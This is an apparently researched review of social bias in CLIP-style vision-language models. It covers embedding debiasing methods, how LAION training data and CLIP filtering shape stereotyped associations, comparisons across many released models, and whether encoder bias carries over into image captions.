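Most removal methods leave the network intact and adjust the embeddings it produces. The simplest version works like this:

1. The text encoder turns "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" into embeddings.
2. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of what they share, such as "doctor", and leaves a direction that represents gender.
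3. The method splits any other embedding into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it.
4. It deletes the part along the gender direction and scales the rest back to length one.

If *e* is the original embedding and *g* is the gender direction, scaled to length one, the new embedding is

$$u=\frac{e-(e\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert e-(e\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The result is equally similar to the two prompts in step 1. However, *u* no longer points in quite the same direction as *e*, so its similarities to other pictures and texts change too. The gender direction can also contain useful information, for example when a user searches for "a woman in a red coat".

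Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, reduced bias by adding a few learned embeddings to the start of each text prompt. They trained these embeddings against a second network that predicted the person's group, adjusting the embeddings to make its predictions less accurate. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, they also trained on CLIP's usual task of matching pictures with text.

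Other methods change the embeddings directly. CLIP-clip deletes the dimensions that reveal most about the attribute, and Biased-prompts applies a projection to text embeddings only. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2025) argues that both can damage the match between pictures and texts, because Biased-prompts leaves the picture embeddings unchanged and CLIP-clip deletes the same dimensions from both, which assumes that bias takes the same form in each. Its own method trains a small network to estimate the biased part of each embedding, then subtracts that part from both pictures and texts. Training makes the picture and text estimates more consistent and brings together the embeddings of texts that differ only in the group they name, such as "male dancer" and "female dancer".

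*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that needs no training and no labelled pictures. A language model writes several wordings for each group, such as "a male doctor" and "a masculine doctor", and the method averages their embeddings before calculating the direction. It then shrinks the demographic part by an amount calculated from a formula, instead of deleting it.

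Suppose an embedding has a demographic part of length 0.6 and a remaining part of length 0.8. Deleting the demographic part would reduce the embedding's cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.80. The formula instead shrinks that part to about 0.24, which gives a similarity of 0.92. It therefore keeps 40% of the demographic part and loses 40% as much similarity as deletion would. When the demographic part is very small, the formula keeps about 38% of it.

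### What removal gains and costs

Lian and colleagues compared several methods on image search, using the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. They measured skew with MaxSkew@1000, by gender on Flickr30K and by gender and skin tone together on COCO. They measured accuracy by how often the right picture appeared in the top five results.

| Method | Skew, Flickr30K | Accuracy, Flickr30K | Skew, COCO | Accuracy, COCO |
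|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Learned prompts (Berg and colleagues) | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Biased-prompts, basic version | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The closed-form method reduced skew about as much as CLIP-clip and lost much less accuracy. But more than half of the original skew remained on Flickr30K, and three-quarters remained on COCO. The learned prompts may do better on portraits, because they were trained on pictures of faces and this test used whole scenes. Adjusting both pictures and texts also helped. On Flickr30K, the closed-form method left a skew of 0.134 when applied to pictures alone and 0.133 when applied to texts alone.

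The "utility guarantees" in the paper's title limit how far the adjusted embeddings can move, but not how much accuracy a product can lose. The limit is also loose. Even if the demographic part had a length of only 0.1 in both the picture and text embeddings, the paper's bound would allow their similarity to change by about 0.12, six times the 0.02 gap that is enough to produce a confident label.

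The joint method's gains depended heavily on the type of picture. This table shows gender MaxSkew before and after removal, along with ImageNet accuracy, for networks trained on FairFace.

| CLIP version | Skew, FairFace | Skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.218 → 0.080 | 0.478 → 0.446 | 68.31% → 68.05% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.138 → 0.090 | 0.485 → 0.466 | 63.39% → 62.52% |
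| ViT-L/14 | 0.185 → 0.106 | 0.487 → 0.475 | 75.55% → 75.40% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.193 → 0.138 | 0.483 → 0.466 | 77.95% → 77.67% |

On close-up faces like those used in training, the method removed about 30% to 60% of the skew. On FACET's photographs of people at work, it removed 7% at most. With the remaining skew of 0.446, the favoured gender still appears roughly 1.56 times as often as its share of the collection, compared with 1.61 times before. A developer who tested only on FairFace would greatly overestimate the benefit for an ordinary photo search.

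Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The older methods reduced accuracy more in some of the same tests. CLIP-clip lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 by 3.8 points, and Biased-prompts lowered that of ViT-B/16 by 3.2. Trying to remove a bias can also make it worse. Applying Biased-prompts to age bias in ViT-B/16 raised the age skew on FairFace from 0.657 to 0.777.

Adjusting text embeddings can also make an image generator less likely to produce the gender a prompt asks for. Lian and colleagues adjusted the text embeddings used by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then prompted it for people of a stated gender. On five difficult prompts, the original model produced the requested gender 75.4% of the time. The closed-form method lowered this to 74.6%, and the basic version of Biased-prompts lowered it to 53.4%.

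### Attributes that nobody targeted

There is little evidence on whether these methods leave other biases unchanged. The main results for the joint and closed-form methods cover only the attributes that each adjustment targeted. A study that removes gender and measures only gender can't show whether associations with race or age became stronger.

Some results suggest that a model adjusted for one bias should also be checked for others. In the attention-head study, neutralising the head most responsible for gender bias slightly increased age bias for guards. In the So-B-IT audit, DebiasCLIP, the model adjusted for gender, had the most racial bias of those tested, though the adjustment may not be the cause.

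Removing bias for several attributes at once can weaken the effect on each. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, removing age bias alone from ViT-B/16 lowered the age skew on FairFace from 0.657 to 0.608. Removing gender, age and race bias together lowered it only to 0.649.

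## What the training data and comparisons of released models show

A contrastive model starts with random weights, so what it associates with women or Black people must come largely from the images and captions it trains on. Researchers have tried to trace these associations by counting what training datasets contain and by comparing released models that differ in size or data. Much of this work uses LAION's datasets because OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train the original CLIP.

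### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly everyone they could find in that dataset. LAION distributes web addresses rather than pictures, and some pictures had already disappeared. The team's copy, from September 2022, held 376 million pairs, about 91% of the original. The labelling worked like this:

1. An object detector drew a box around each person. One annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 82.5% were entirely correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% missed someone.
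2. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
3. Three chat models that accept pictures labelled the perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a classifier on them.
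4. For perceived race, the team searched the captions for words linked to each of seven groups, such as the names of countries. They kept boxes that all three chat models assigned to the same group, and trained another classifier on a sample of these.
5. The two classifiers, both based on SigLIP, then labelled every box.

On held-out pictures, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures overstate accuracy because the held-out pictures had passed the same agreement test and so were easier than average. As a better check, two people labelled 648 pictures. They and the classifier never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". For race, agreement between the annotators and the classifier was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators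 agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65.

Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appeared in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no usable cue to race.

The much larger LAION-5B has a similar mix. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed 79,902 faces from a random sample. The share classified as male was 57% to 61% with one classifier and above 70% with another, while the share classified as White was 50% to 60% with both. The male majority was larger in the multilingual part of the dataset than in the English part, so adding other languages did not even out the genders.

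### Who appears beside crime words

An unbalanced dataset doesn't necessarily teach a model stereotypes. For example, if a dataset has twice as many men as women, but the same fraction of each group appears in pictures with "thief" in the caption, a model wouldn't learn from the captions to link that word with men. Girrbach and colleagues therefore compared each group's share of the whole dataset with its share of the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 crime words, including "terrorist", "arrest" and "warrant". They left out pictures with mixed or unclear labels.

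| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. If a group made up 5% of all the labelled pictures, an increase of 206% would bring it to about 15% of those with crime words.

The counts do not show that the captions call these people criminals. A caption containing "arrest" may accompany a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and the word list includes "battery", which also appears in advertisements for phones. But contrastive training does not distinguish between these uses, so it can still move the embedding of a police officer's photograph closer to that of "arrest".

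The figure for Middle Eastern people is the least certain. The team trained the race classifier on pictures found partly through country names, and it may rely on clothing or settings common in news photographs. That would inflate the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels can bring the labelling models' biases into the analysis.

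The figure for White people is also relevant to OpenAI's audit, in which CLIP gave crime-related labels to White people more often than to any other group. If OpenAI's training data resemble LAION-400M, weak competing labels are a more likely cause of that result than the captions.

The tone of the captions also differs. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those with men were negative, compared with 21% of those with women and 40% of those with Middle Eastern people. The pictures may also contribute to stereotyped associations. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that expression-recognition software labelled men's faces in LAION-5B as angry, and women's as happy, more often than chance would predict. Since CLIP rates smiling faces more positively, a model could learn to place women closer to pleasant words even from neutral captions. But the software is right only about two-thirds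 of the time on its own benchmark, and it may be biased by the same stereotype.

### How well the data predict gender bias

To connect the dataset with a model, Girrbach and colleagues calculated two numbers for each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The first describes the data. Among captions that contain the word *c*, let *W<sub>c</sub>* be the number whose pictures show only women and *M<sub>c</sub>* the number whose pictures show only men. The share of women is then

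$$f(c)=\frac{W_c}{W_c+M_c}$$

The other number, *d*(*c*), describes the model. It is the word's average cosine similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, in standard deviations, much like an SC-EAT score. The team then fitted a straight line that predicts *d*(*c*) from *f*(*c*) and measured how well it fits:

$$\hat d(c)=a+b\,f(c),\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\hat d(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\bar d\right)^2}$$

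Here *d̄* is the average of *d*(*c*) over all words. *R*² is 1 if every word lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than that average.

For a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, *R*² was 0.71 when the probe images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other image sets. Eleven other CLIP models showed the same trends. The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT word list, probably because many of its words are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

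The paper summarises this as predicting 60% to 70% of gender bias from the data, but *R*² measures only how well the data explain differences between words, such as why "nurse" leans further towards women than "sailor" does. If a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount, *R*² would not change. *R*² also doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the pattern in the data, because bias in the data and bias in the model are measured in different units.

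A good linear fit also doesn't prove that these captions caused the bias. Related words may contribute. If "nurse" often appears near "caring", and "caring" appears beside pictures of women, the model could link nurses with women even without many pictures of female nurses. Girrbach and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future research. A model's bias may also have influenced the data, because LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to choose which pairs to keep.

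The same LAION-400M counts predicted the gender balance of the people generated by the image generator Stable Diffusion with an *R*² of 0.63 to 0.64, although its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B. Counts from one web dataset can apparently predict the bias of a model trained on another, presumably because the same patterns are common across much of the web. The fit therefore reveals little about the effect of particular training pictures.

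The training data seems to be the best explanation for why a model that began with random weights ranks thousands of words in nearly the same order as they rank in its captions. A direct test would be to change the captions or pictures and train the model again.

The straight line leaves 30% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and fitting curves instead reduced that by only one to three percentage points. The remainder should not be read as bias that the model added, because errors in the gender labels lower the fit and changing the probe images alone moved *R*² from 0.57 to 0.71.

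For race, the team's results were inconclusive because too few captions pair the words with pictures of people who aren't White. So although Middle Eastern people appear beside crime words about three times as often as expected, the study does not establish how much this contributes to a model's associations. The So-B-IT audit did find an association in the same direction, with "terrorist" the crime word most strongly associated with Middle Eastern faces. Hamidieh and colleagues also looked for the source of some of the stereotypes from that audit and found the same ones in a large training dataset, but these selected examples are weaker evidence than a comparison across thousands of words.

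### What changed when LAION grew

In a 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues tested the hope that larger datasets would dilute harmful content. They ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They counted captions that the detector gave a more than 50% probability of being hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive. The rate was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B-en.

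That is a relative increase in what an imperfect detector flags. It flagged a joke telling a man to burn his trousers, for example, rating it 52% likely to be aggressive. LAION also used a looser CLIP filter for the larger dataset, which may account for some of the increase.

The effect on models turned out to depend on their size. The 2023 audit had compared two ViT-L/14 models and found that the one trained on more data labelled far more Black men "criminal". Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test on 14 models, using the same eight labels and the same 597 portraits. In the large ViT-L models, the move to more data raised the rate of "criminal" labels by about 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, the rates fell:

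| Men labelled "criminal" | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.0% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Latino | 84.1% | 38.5% | 98.1% | 51.0% |

With ViT-B/16, the rate for White men fell from 62.6% to 26.9%, but Black men went from receiving the label 1.4 times as often as White men to 1.8 times as often. Whether bias went down therefore depends on whether an auditor looks at the rate or the ratio. As in the 2023 audit, the rates themselves are not very informative, because "human being" was the only inoffensive label.

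### Whom a CLIP filter leaves out

The filter used to build these datasets can also change who is represented in them. *Who's in and who's out?* examines the version used in DataComp, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity from a pool of 12.8 billion. For the ViT-B/32 model, the cut-off is 0.281. The researchers inferred who was in the data from the images, captions and source websites.

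The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and countries outside the West. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered pool, and filtering made them scarcer, an effect the paper calls "exclusion amplification". The filter kept data from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites at much higher rates than average.

Part of the Western bias may come from language. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so an accurate caption in another language can score badly. The low score would then reflect CLIP's poor handling of the language rather than a stereotype about the people shown, but filtering by score would still remove the pictures from the next model's training data.

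A filter can also strengthen stereotypes within the data it keeps, by turning a small association in the old model into a large imbalance in the new model's training data. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of pictures of male and female nurses, all captioned "nurse". The old model gives the pictures of women an average score of 0.28 and those of men 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group. A cut-off of 0.28 then keeps half of the pictures of women and about a quarter of those of men, so women make up two-thirds of the nurses that remain.

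### Size, quantity and source

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, data quantity and data source. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, using FairFace portraits and PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The table gives their results for crime-related labels. Each value is a relative gap, as in their ten-language audit, so 1 means one group's rate is double the other's. The race values are averages over all pairs of groups.

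| Model and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
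| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger model had the wider racial gap in five of six comparisons and the wider gender gap in three of six. With OpenAI's data, the gender gap was about four-fifths smaller in the larger model, but with LAION-400M it was wider on both sets of pictures. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B widened the gaps in six of eight comparisons, which is a clear tendency, though the paper describes a uniform increase.

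The effect of the data source is less clear because the paper's abstract conflicts with its table. According to the abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. For crime labels, the table shows the opposite in three of four comparisons for gender and three of four for race. Two teams trained these models, so differences in the training itself could also contribute to the gaps.

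Relative gaps can look worst when models rarely assign the label. On FairFace, the ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B gave crime labels to only 3% of people. With equal numbers of men and women, its relative gap of 2.65 corresponds to rates of about 1.3% and 4.7%. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave crime labels to 8% of people, and its relative gap of 1.19 corresponds to rates of about 5% and 11%. OpenAI's model has the smaller relative gap, but its rates differ by more percentage points and it mislabels more people overall.

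The same problem affects attempts to remove bias. Applying Biased-prompts to OpenAI's ViT-B/32 cut the gender gap on FairFace from 1.19 to 0.11, but raised the share of people given a crime label from 8% to 28%. On ViT-L/14, the method widened the gap from 0.23 to 1.09. Al Sahili and colleagues recommend testing any such method on the exact model a product will use.

### Comparing 131 models

One odd result can skew a comparison of only a few models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* covers 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, with 26 association tests on each model. The tests measure how much closer a model places a group to pleasant material than to unpleasant material. The researchers fitted a regression to all 3,406 effect sizes to test whether the dataset, architecture, number of parameters or amount of data could explain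 them.

Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. Models trained on DFN data, which its developers had filtered with a neural network to select high-quality pairs, had effect sizes 0.61 higher on average than models trained on Conceptual 12M, a small dataset. The estimated differences from Conceptual 12M were between 0.31 and 0.40 for LAION, OpenAI's data, Google's WebLI and several others. The paper concludes that filtering data for better performance tends to increase social bias.

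The regression does not fully support this conclusion, because some of the tests were not about people. They measured whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, or musical instruments more than weapons, and these tests produced the largest effects. A high score for DFN may partly mean that its models have learned these harmless associations well. Conceptual 12M has lower scores. It replaces people's names with the word "person", which might reduce bias, but a model trained on only 12 million pairs may also have learned associations of every kind less well. Since many datasets come in only one size, the regression has limited power to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the choice of dataset.

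The reported link between bias and performance has the same weakness. Models that did better on 35 standard tasks had stronger flower-insect and instrument-weapon associations, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. In the tests about people, the only significant positive correlation was for race in the picture-only version (0.35). Two gender correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27). The researchers had defined linking women with pleasantness as the stereotype, so the negative values mean that pleasant associations shifted towards men in better models, not that those models were fairer.

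The researchers compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, which is the comparison closest to how products use these models. On average, African American faces were slightly closer to the pleasant words, the opposite of the human stereotype. Results for race varied widely between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Comparing 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 194 models for spurious correlations, meaning shortcuts such as recognising a type of car by the road behind it. Only one of its tests involves a social group. In that test, models classify whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair, and the score is the accuracy for the combination of gender and hair colour on which the model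 does worst, usually blond men. The result is a performance disparity, although an association between blondness and women is a likely cause.

Model size alone had close to zero effect on worst-group accuracy in this test. The cleanest available evidence comes from 26 comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues in which only the model's size changed. The larger model did worse in 16 and better in 10, and the average change was a drop of 0.6 percentage points. Larger models did better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between number of parameters and worst-group accuracy, but they also tend to have better training data.

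Models trained on more data also tended to do better on CelebA, with a correlation of 0.57. The paper also reports that careful data selection improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, but this figure comes from the car test, where models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. On CelebA, the same two sets of models scored 78.0% and 77.7%. The CelebA gap was larger between models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B, which scored 81.1%, and those trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which scored 52.7%, but the CommonPool-1B models were much weaker in general.

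Results for models trained on DFN data depend heavily on the test. Models trained on DFN-5B had the best average on CelebA, at 86.2%, but the DFN family had the highest bias estimate in the 131-model study. A more accurate model scores better on hair colour because there is a correct answer. But a portrait has no correct degree of pleasantness, and a more capable model can learn stereotyped associations with pleasantness more thoroughly.

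### Are larger models more biased?

Model size has no consistent effect on stereotyped associations, and the studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. The 131-model study found no significant average effect of size, which is compatible with large effects in opposite directions. For example, the gender gap narrowed with size in models trained on OpenAI's data and widened in those trained on LAION-400M. A bigger model can fit its training data more closely, so the effect of size should depend on what the data contain and which association the auditor measures.

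Chance probably plays a part too. Developers seldom train a large model several times to see how much the results vary, so a comparison of two released models can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. Results can be erratic. In the car test, moving from ViT-H to the larger ViT-bigG among models trained on MetaCLIP 2 data raised worst-group accuracy from 46.1% to 52.0% with small input images, but lowered it from 76.8% to 31.2% with larger ones.

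Findings on dataset size are just as mixed. Berg and colleagues linked larger datasets with less gender bias in nine models, but the 131-model study did not confirm this. Wolfe and colleagues found across 43 models that the larger the training dataset, the more closely the structure of a model's first impressions of faces resembled that of human impressions. More data can help a model recognise blond men and also teach it subtler prejudices. We can't expect it to correct an imbalance if the new pages have the same mix as the old ones, as they largely do in LAION-5B.

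Dataset choice is the most consistently supported influence on bias, but no dataset is best on every test. A good audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about a larger or smaller version, even one from the same developer.

### Balancing the data before training

Researchers can test the causal role of the data by changing it and training the model again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google did this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024). Their method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching, evens out how often each group appears and weakens correlations between group and other attributes, such as the correlation between perceived gender and occupation. Weakening these correlations matters because a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still show nearly all its nurses as women.

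Balancing the training data reduced bias, which supports the view that the data are a cause of bias and not just a good predictor of it. Further training on balanced data worked well against a general preference for one gender, but less well against associations between gender and particular concepts. Balancing also tended to make models more accurate at labelling pictures, but sometimes made image search worse. Better data and model designs reduced the loss in search performance.

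Google later used the technique to prepare the training data for SigLIP 2, released in 2025. The ten-language audit found improvement in that model's associations for warmth and power but not for crime. On the CelebA hair-colour test, SigLIP 2 models averaged 86.4% for the worst group and the original SigLIP models 87.0%. Google also changed the training method, so neither result isolates the effect of balancing.

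## Whether the associations carry over into captions

Search and labelling systems compare a picture with words that someone supplies. A captioning model generates the words itself, using more than the CLIP embedding. This makes bias transfer, the extent to which bias in the embeddings predicts bias in the output, harder to establish for captions than for search.

### Where a stereotype can enter

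In a typical captioning system, the projector passes the image encoder's output to the language model. The language model writes the caption piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation based on the picture, the user's instruction and the text so far. Developers train the projector on captioned pictures and often train the language model further.

Suppose a captioning system describes a woman in a white coat as a nurse. The association could come from the encoder, which may represent her much as it represents nurses. It could come from the captions used to train the projector, if they called most women in white coats nurses. Or it could come from the language model, which may have received only "woman" and "white coat" from the encoder and added "nurse" based on what it had learned from text. The caption is the same in each case, but fixing the encoder would help only in the first.

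Example captions in a prompt can affect a model's output even when the encoder doesn't change. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six models with example pictures and captions in their prompts. Examples that mentioned one gender shifted the models' captions towards that gender, but had no such effect on their answers to questions about pictures. Standard measures of caption quality did not detect the shift.

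### Early captioners and the LIC measure

Researchers were studying bias in captions before CLIP existed. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) found that captioning models tend to exaggerate biases in their training data and rely too heavily on context. To correct this, the researchers trained a model, the Equalizer, to give both genders equal probability when the person was hidden and to predict gender confidently when the person was visible.

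A caption can get the gender right and still be stereotyped in its other words. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore devised LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). It measures how much easier it is to guess a person's gender from a model's captions than from human ones:

1. The researchers replace gendered words such as "woman" with a neutral marker in both sets of captions.
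2. In the human captions, they also blank out every word the model never uses, so that the two vocabularies match.
3. They train one classifier on the human captions and another on the model's captions to guess the gender of the person shown.
4. They test each classifier on other captions and weight every correct guess by the classifier's confidence.

If *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence, then

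$$\text{LIC}=\underbrace{\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i c_i}_{\text{model's captions}}-\underbrace{\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i c_i}_{\text{human captions}}$$

If the captions contained no gender cues, a classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives 25 for either term. A positive LIC means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human-written captions do.

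The team tested nine captioners on COCO, all of designs older than CLIP. These are four of them:

| Captioner | Captions with the wrong gender | Score for model's captions | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 48.5 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ | 12.9% | 46.7 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 51.3 | 11.8 |

The Equalizer reduced gender errors but had the highest LIC of the nine captioners. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia suggest that a model trained to get the gender right also produces words associated with that gender, even when the picture doesn't support them. They also found amplification by skin tone in all nine captioners, using labels from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), which collected paid annotators' judgments of the skin colour and gender of 28,315 people in COCO pictures.

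Human captions scored about 39, far above 25, presumably because COCO's photographs show men and women doing different things. Subtracting the human score corrects for this imperfectly, because a captioner that always uses the same stock phrase for a scene makes guessing easier without saying anything false. The score also depends on the classifier. NIC scored 3.7 with a small network trained from scratch and −0.8 with a fine-tuned BERT language model, although the Equalizer ranked worst with both. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that LIC does not show the direction of the bias, since a model might mention a knife less often because it sees a woman, or a woman less often because it sees a knife.

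To find the source of the bias, the team hid parts of the pictures. With the person and the most gender-linked object both covered, the score for OSCAR's captions fell only from 48.5 to 39.0, still well above 25. The researchers conclude that the language model is a major source of bias. They may be right, but the rest of the scene could also have supplied clues, since a kitchen is still recognisable with the cook covered.

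### Ten captioners with different encoders

*Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that bias may not transfer. In five models from three families, how much a model amplified bias before further training was unrelated to how much it amplified bias afterwards. The tests covered question answering, visual reasoning and search, but not captioning.

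Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran a larger test on CLIP. They measured bias in 29 models that differed in architecture, amount of data and length of training. They then chose ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but varying bias, and built captioning systems on them.

Each system joined one of the ten encoders to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. The team froze both and trained only a two-layer projector between them, first on about 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions, answers and instructions. They used the same data and settings for every system, so any consistent difference between the systems should come from the encoder.

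The researchers measured each encoder's bias by the gap between groups in how often the right caption appeared in its top five results, and by MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace. For the finished systems, they measured gaps between groups in caption quality and in accuracy at answering questions. They also measured stereotyped patterns, using LIC for captions and, for question answering, a count of how often answers coincided with each group. Combining these measures with different attributes gave 28 rank correlations between the encoders' bias and the finished systems' bias.

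None of the correlations between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished system was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest, 0.61 (*p* = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the finished system. An encoder that worked better for lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to a system that did so, and the same was true of gender.

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.5 would usually go undetected. The study is good evidence against a strong link that holds across measures and tasks, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

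Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to convergence. Every projector has to learn to produce vectors that the same frozen language model can use, so the ten systems end up representing pictures in much the same way. To test this, they calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures within each model, then compared these similarities between models. The average match rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the projectors, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

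This is weaker support than it looks, because they compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high whenever all the numbers are positive and close together. If the similarities between pictures averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of two models, the cosine similarity between their lists would be about 0.997 even if the lists were uncorrelated. An ordinary correlation would be a better test. All ten projectors also learned from the same captions, so the experiment can't show whether the frozen language model or the shared training data caused any convergence.

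### A model's rank depends on the pictures

The same study found that bias in the encoders themselves varied between kinds of pictures. The team sorted a set of captioned web photographs into clusters and kept five groups of at least 100 pictures that all 29 models had clustered together. They ranked the models by bias on each group and compared each ranking with the one for the whole collection.

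| Group of pictures | Correlation with overall ranking, gender | Correlation with overall ranking, skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Some groups may contain little more than 100 pictures, so chance could explain part of the changes in ranking. Even so, an encoder's overall bias score poorly predicts its bias on a particular kind of picture. This may also help explain the weak correlations with captions, since the researchers often measured bias before and after on different sets of pictures.

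### Why search and captioning give different answers

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.83 between association scores and search results, which seems to conflict with these results. But search ranks pictures by the same cosine similarities used to calculate the association score, whereas a captioning system's projector and language model can weaken or override an association.

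The two studies also compare different things. The search study took one model at a time and tested whether the pictures with the most negative associations retrieved the most negative words. Ramos and colleagues tested whether the most biased models produced the most biased systems. If all ten encoders placed a certain man's face close to "angry", and all ten systems described him as angry, the association would predict the caption within each model. But there would be no correlation across models, because they would all be equally biased.

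So both findings can be true, and the lack of correlation across models does not show that captions are free of the encoder's stereotypes. The evidence from Ramos and colleagues supports the conclusion that picking the least biased of several similar CLIP models gives little assurance of less biased captions. It does not support their broader conclusion that bias in the original model is largely irrelevant to bias in the finished system.

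A direct test would apply the search study's design to captions. Researchers would score a thousand faces for pleasantness in the embeddings, have a captioning system describe each one, and check whether the faces with negative scores received more negative descriptions. The closest existing test is a small experiment in *BendVLM* (2024). It used ClipCap, an unusual captioner that receives only CLIP's final embedding. The researchers picked 20 pictures with harmful captions and adjusted the embeddings to reduce bias. Six captions became less harmful, three became more harmful and 11 were no better or worse. This shows that the embedding can affect the caption, but starting with harmful captions made improvement more likely than deterioration.

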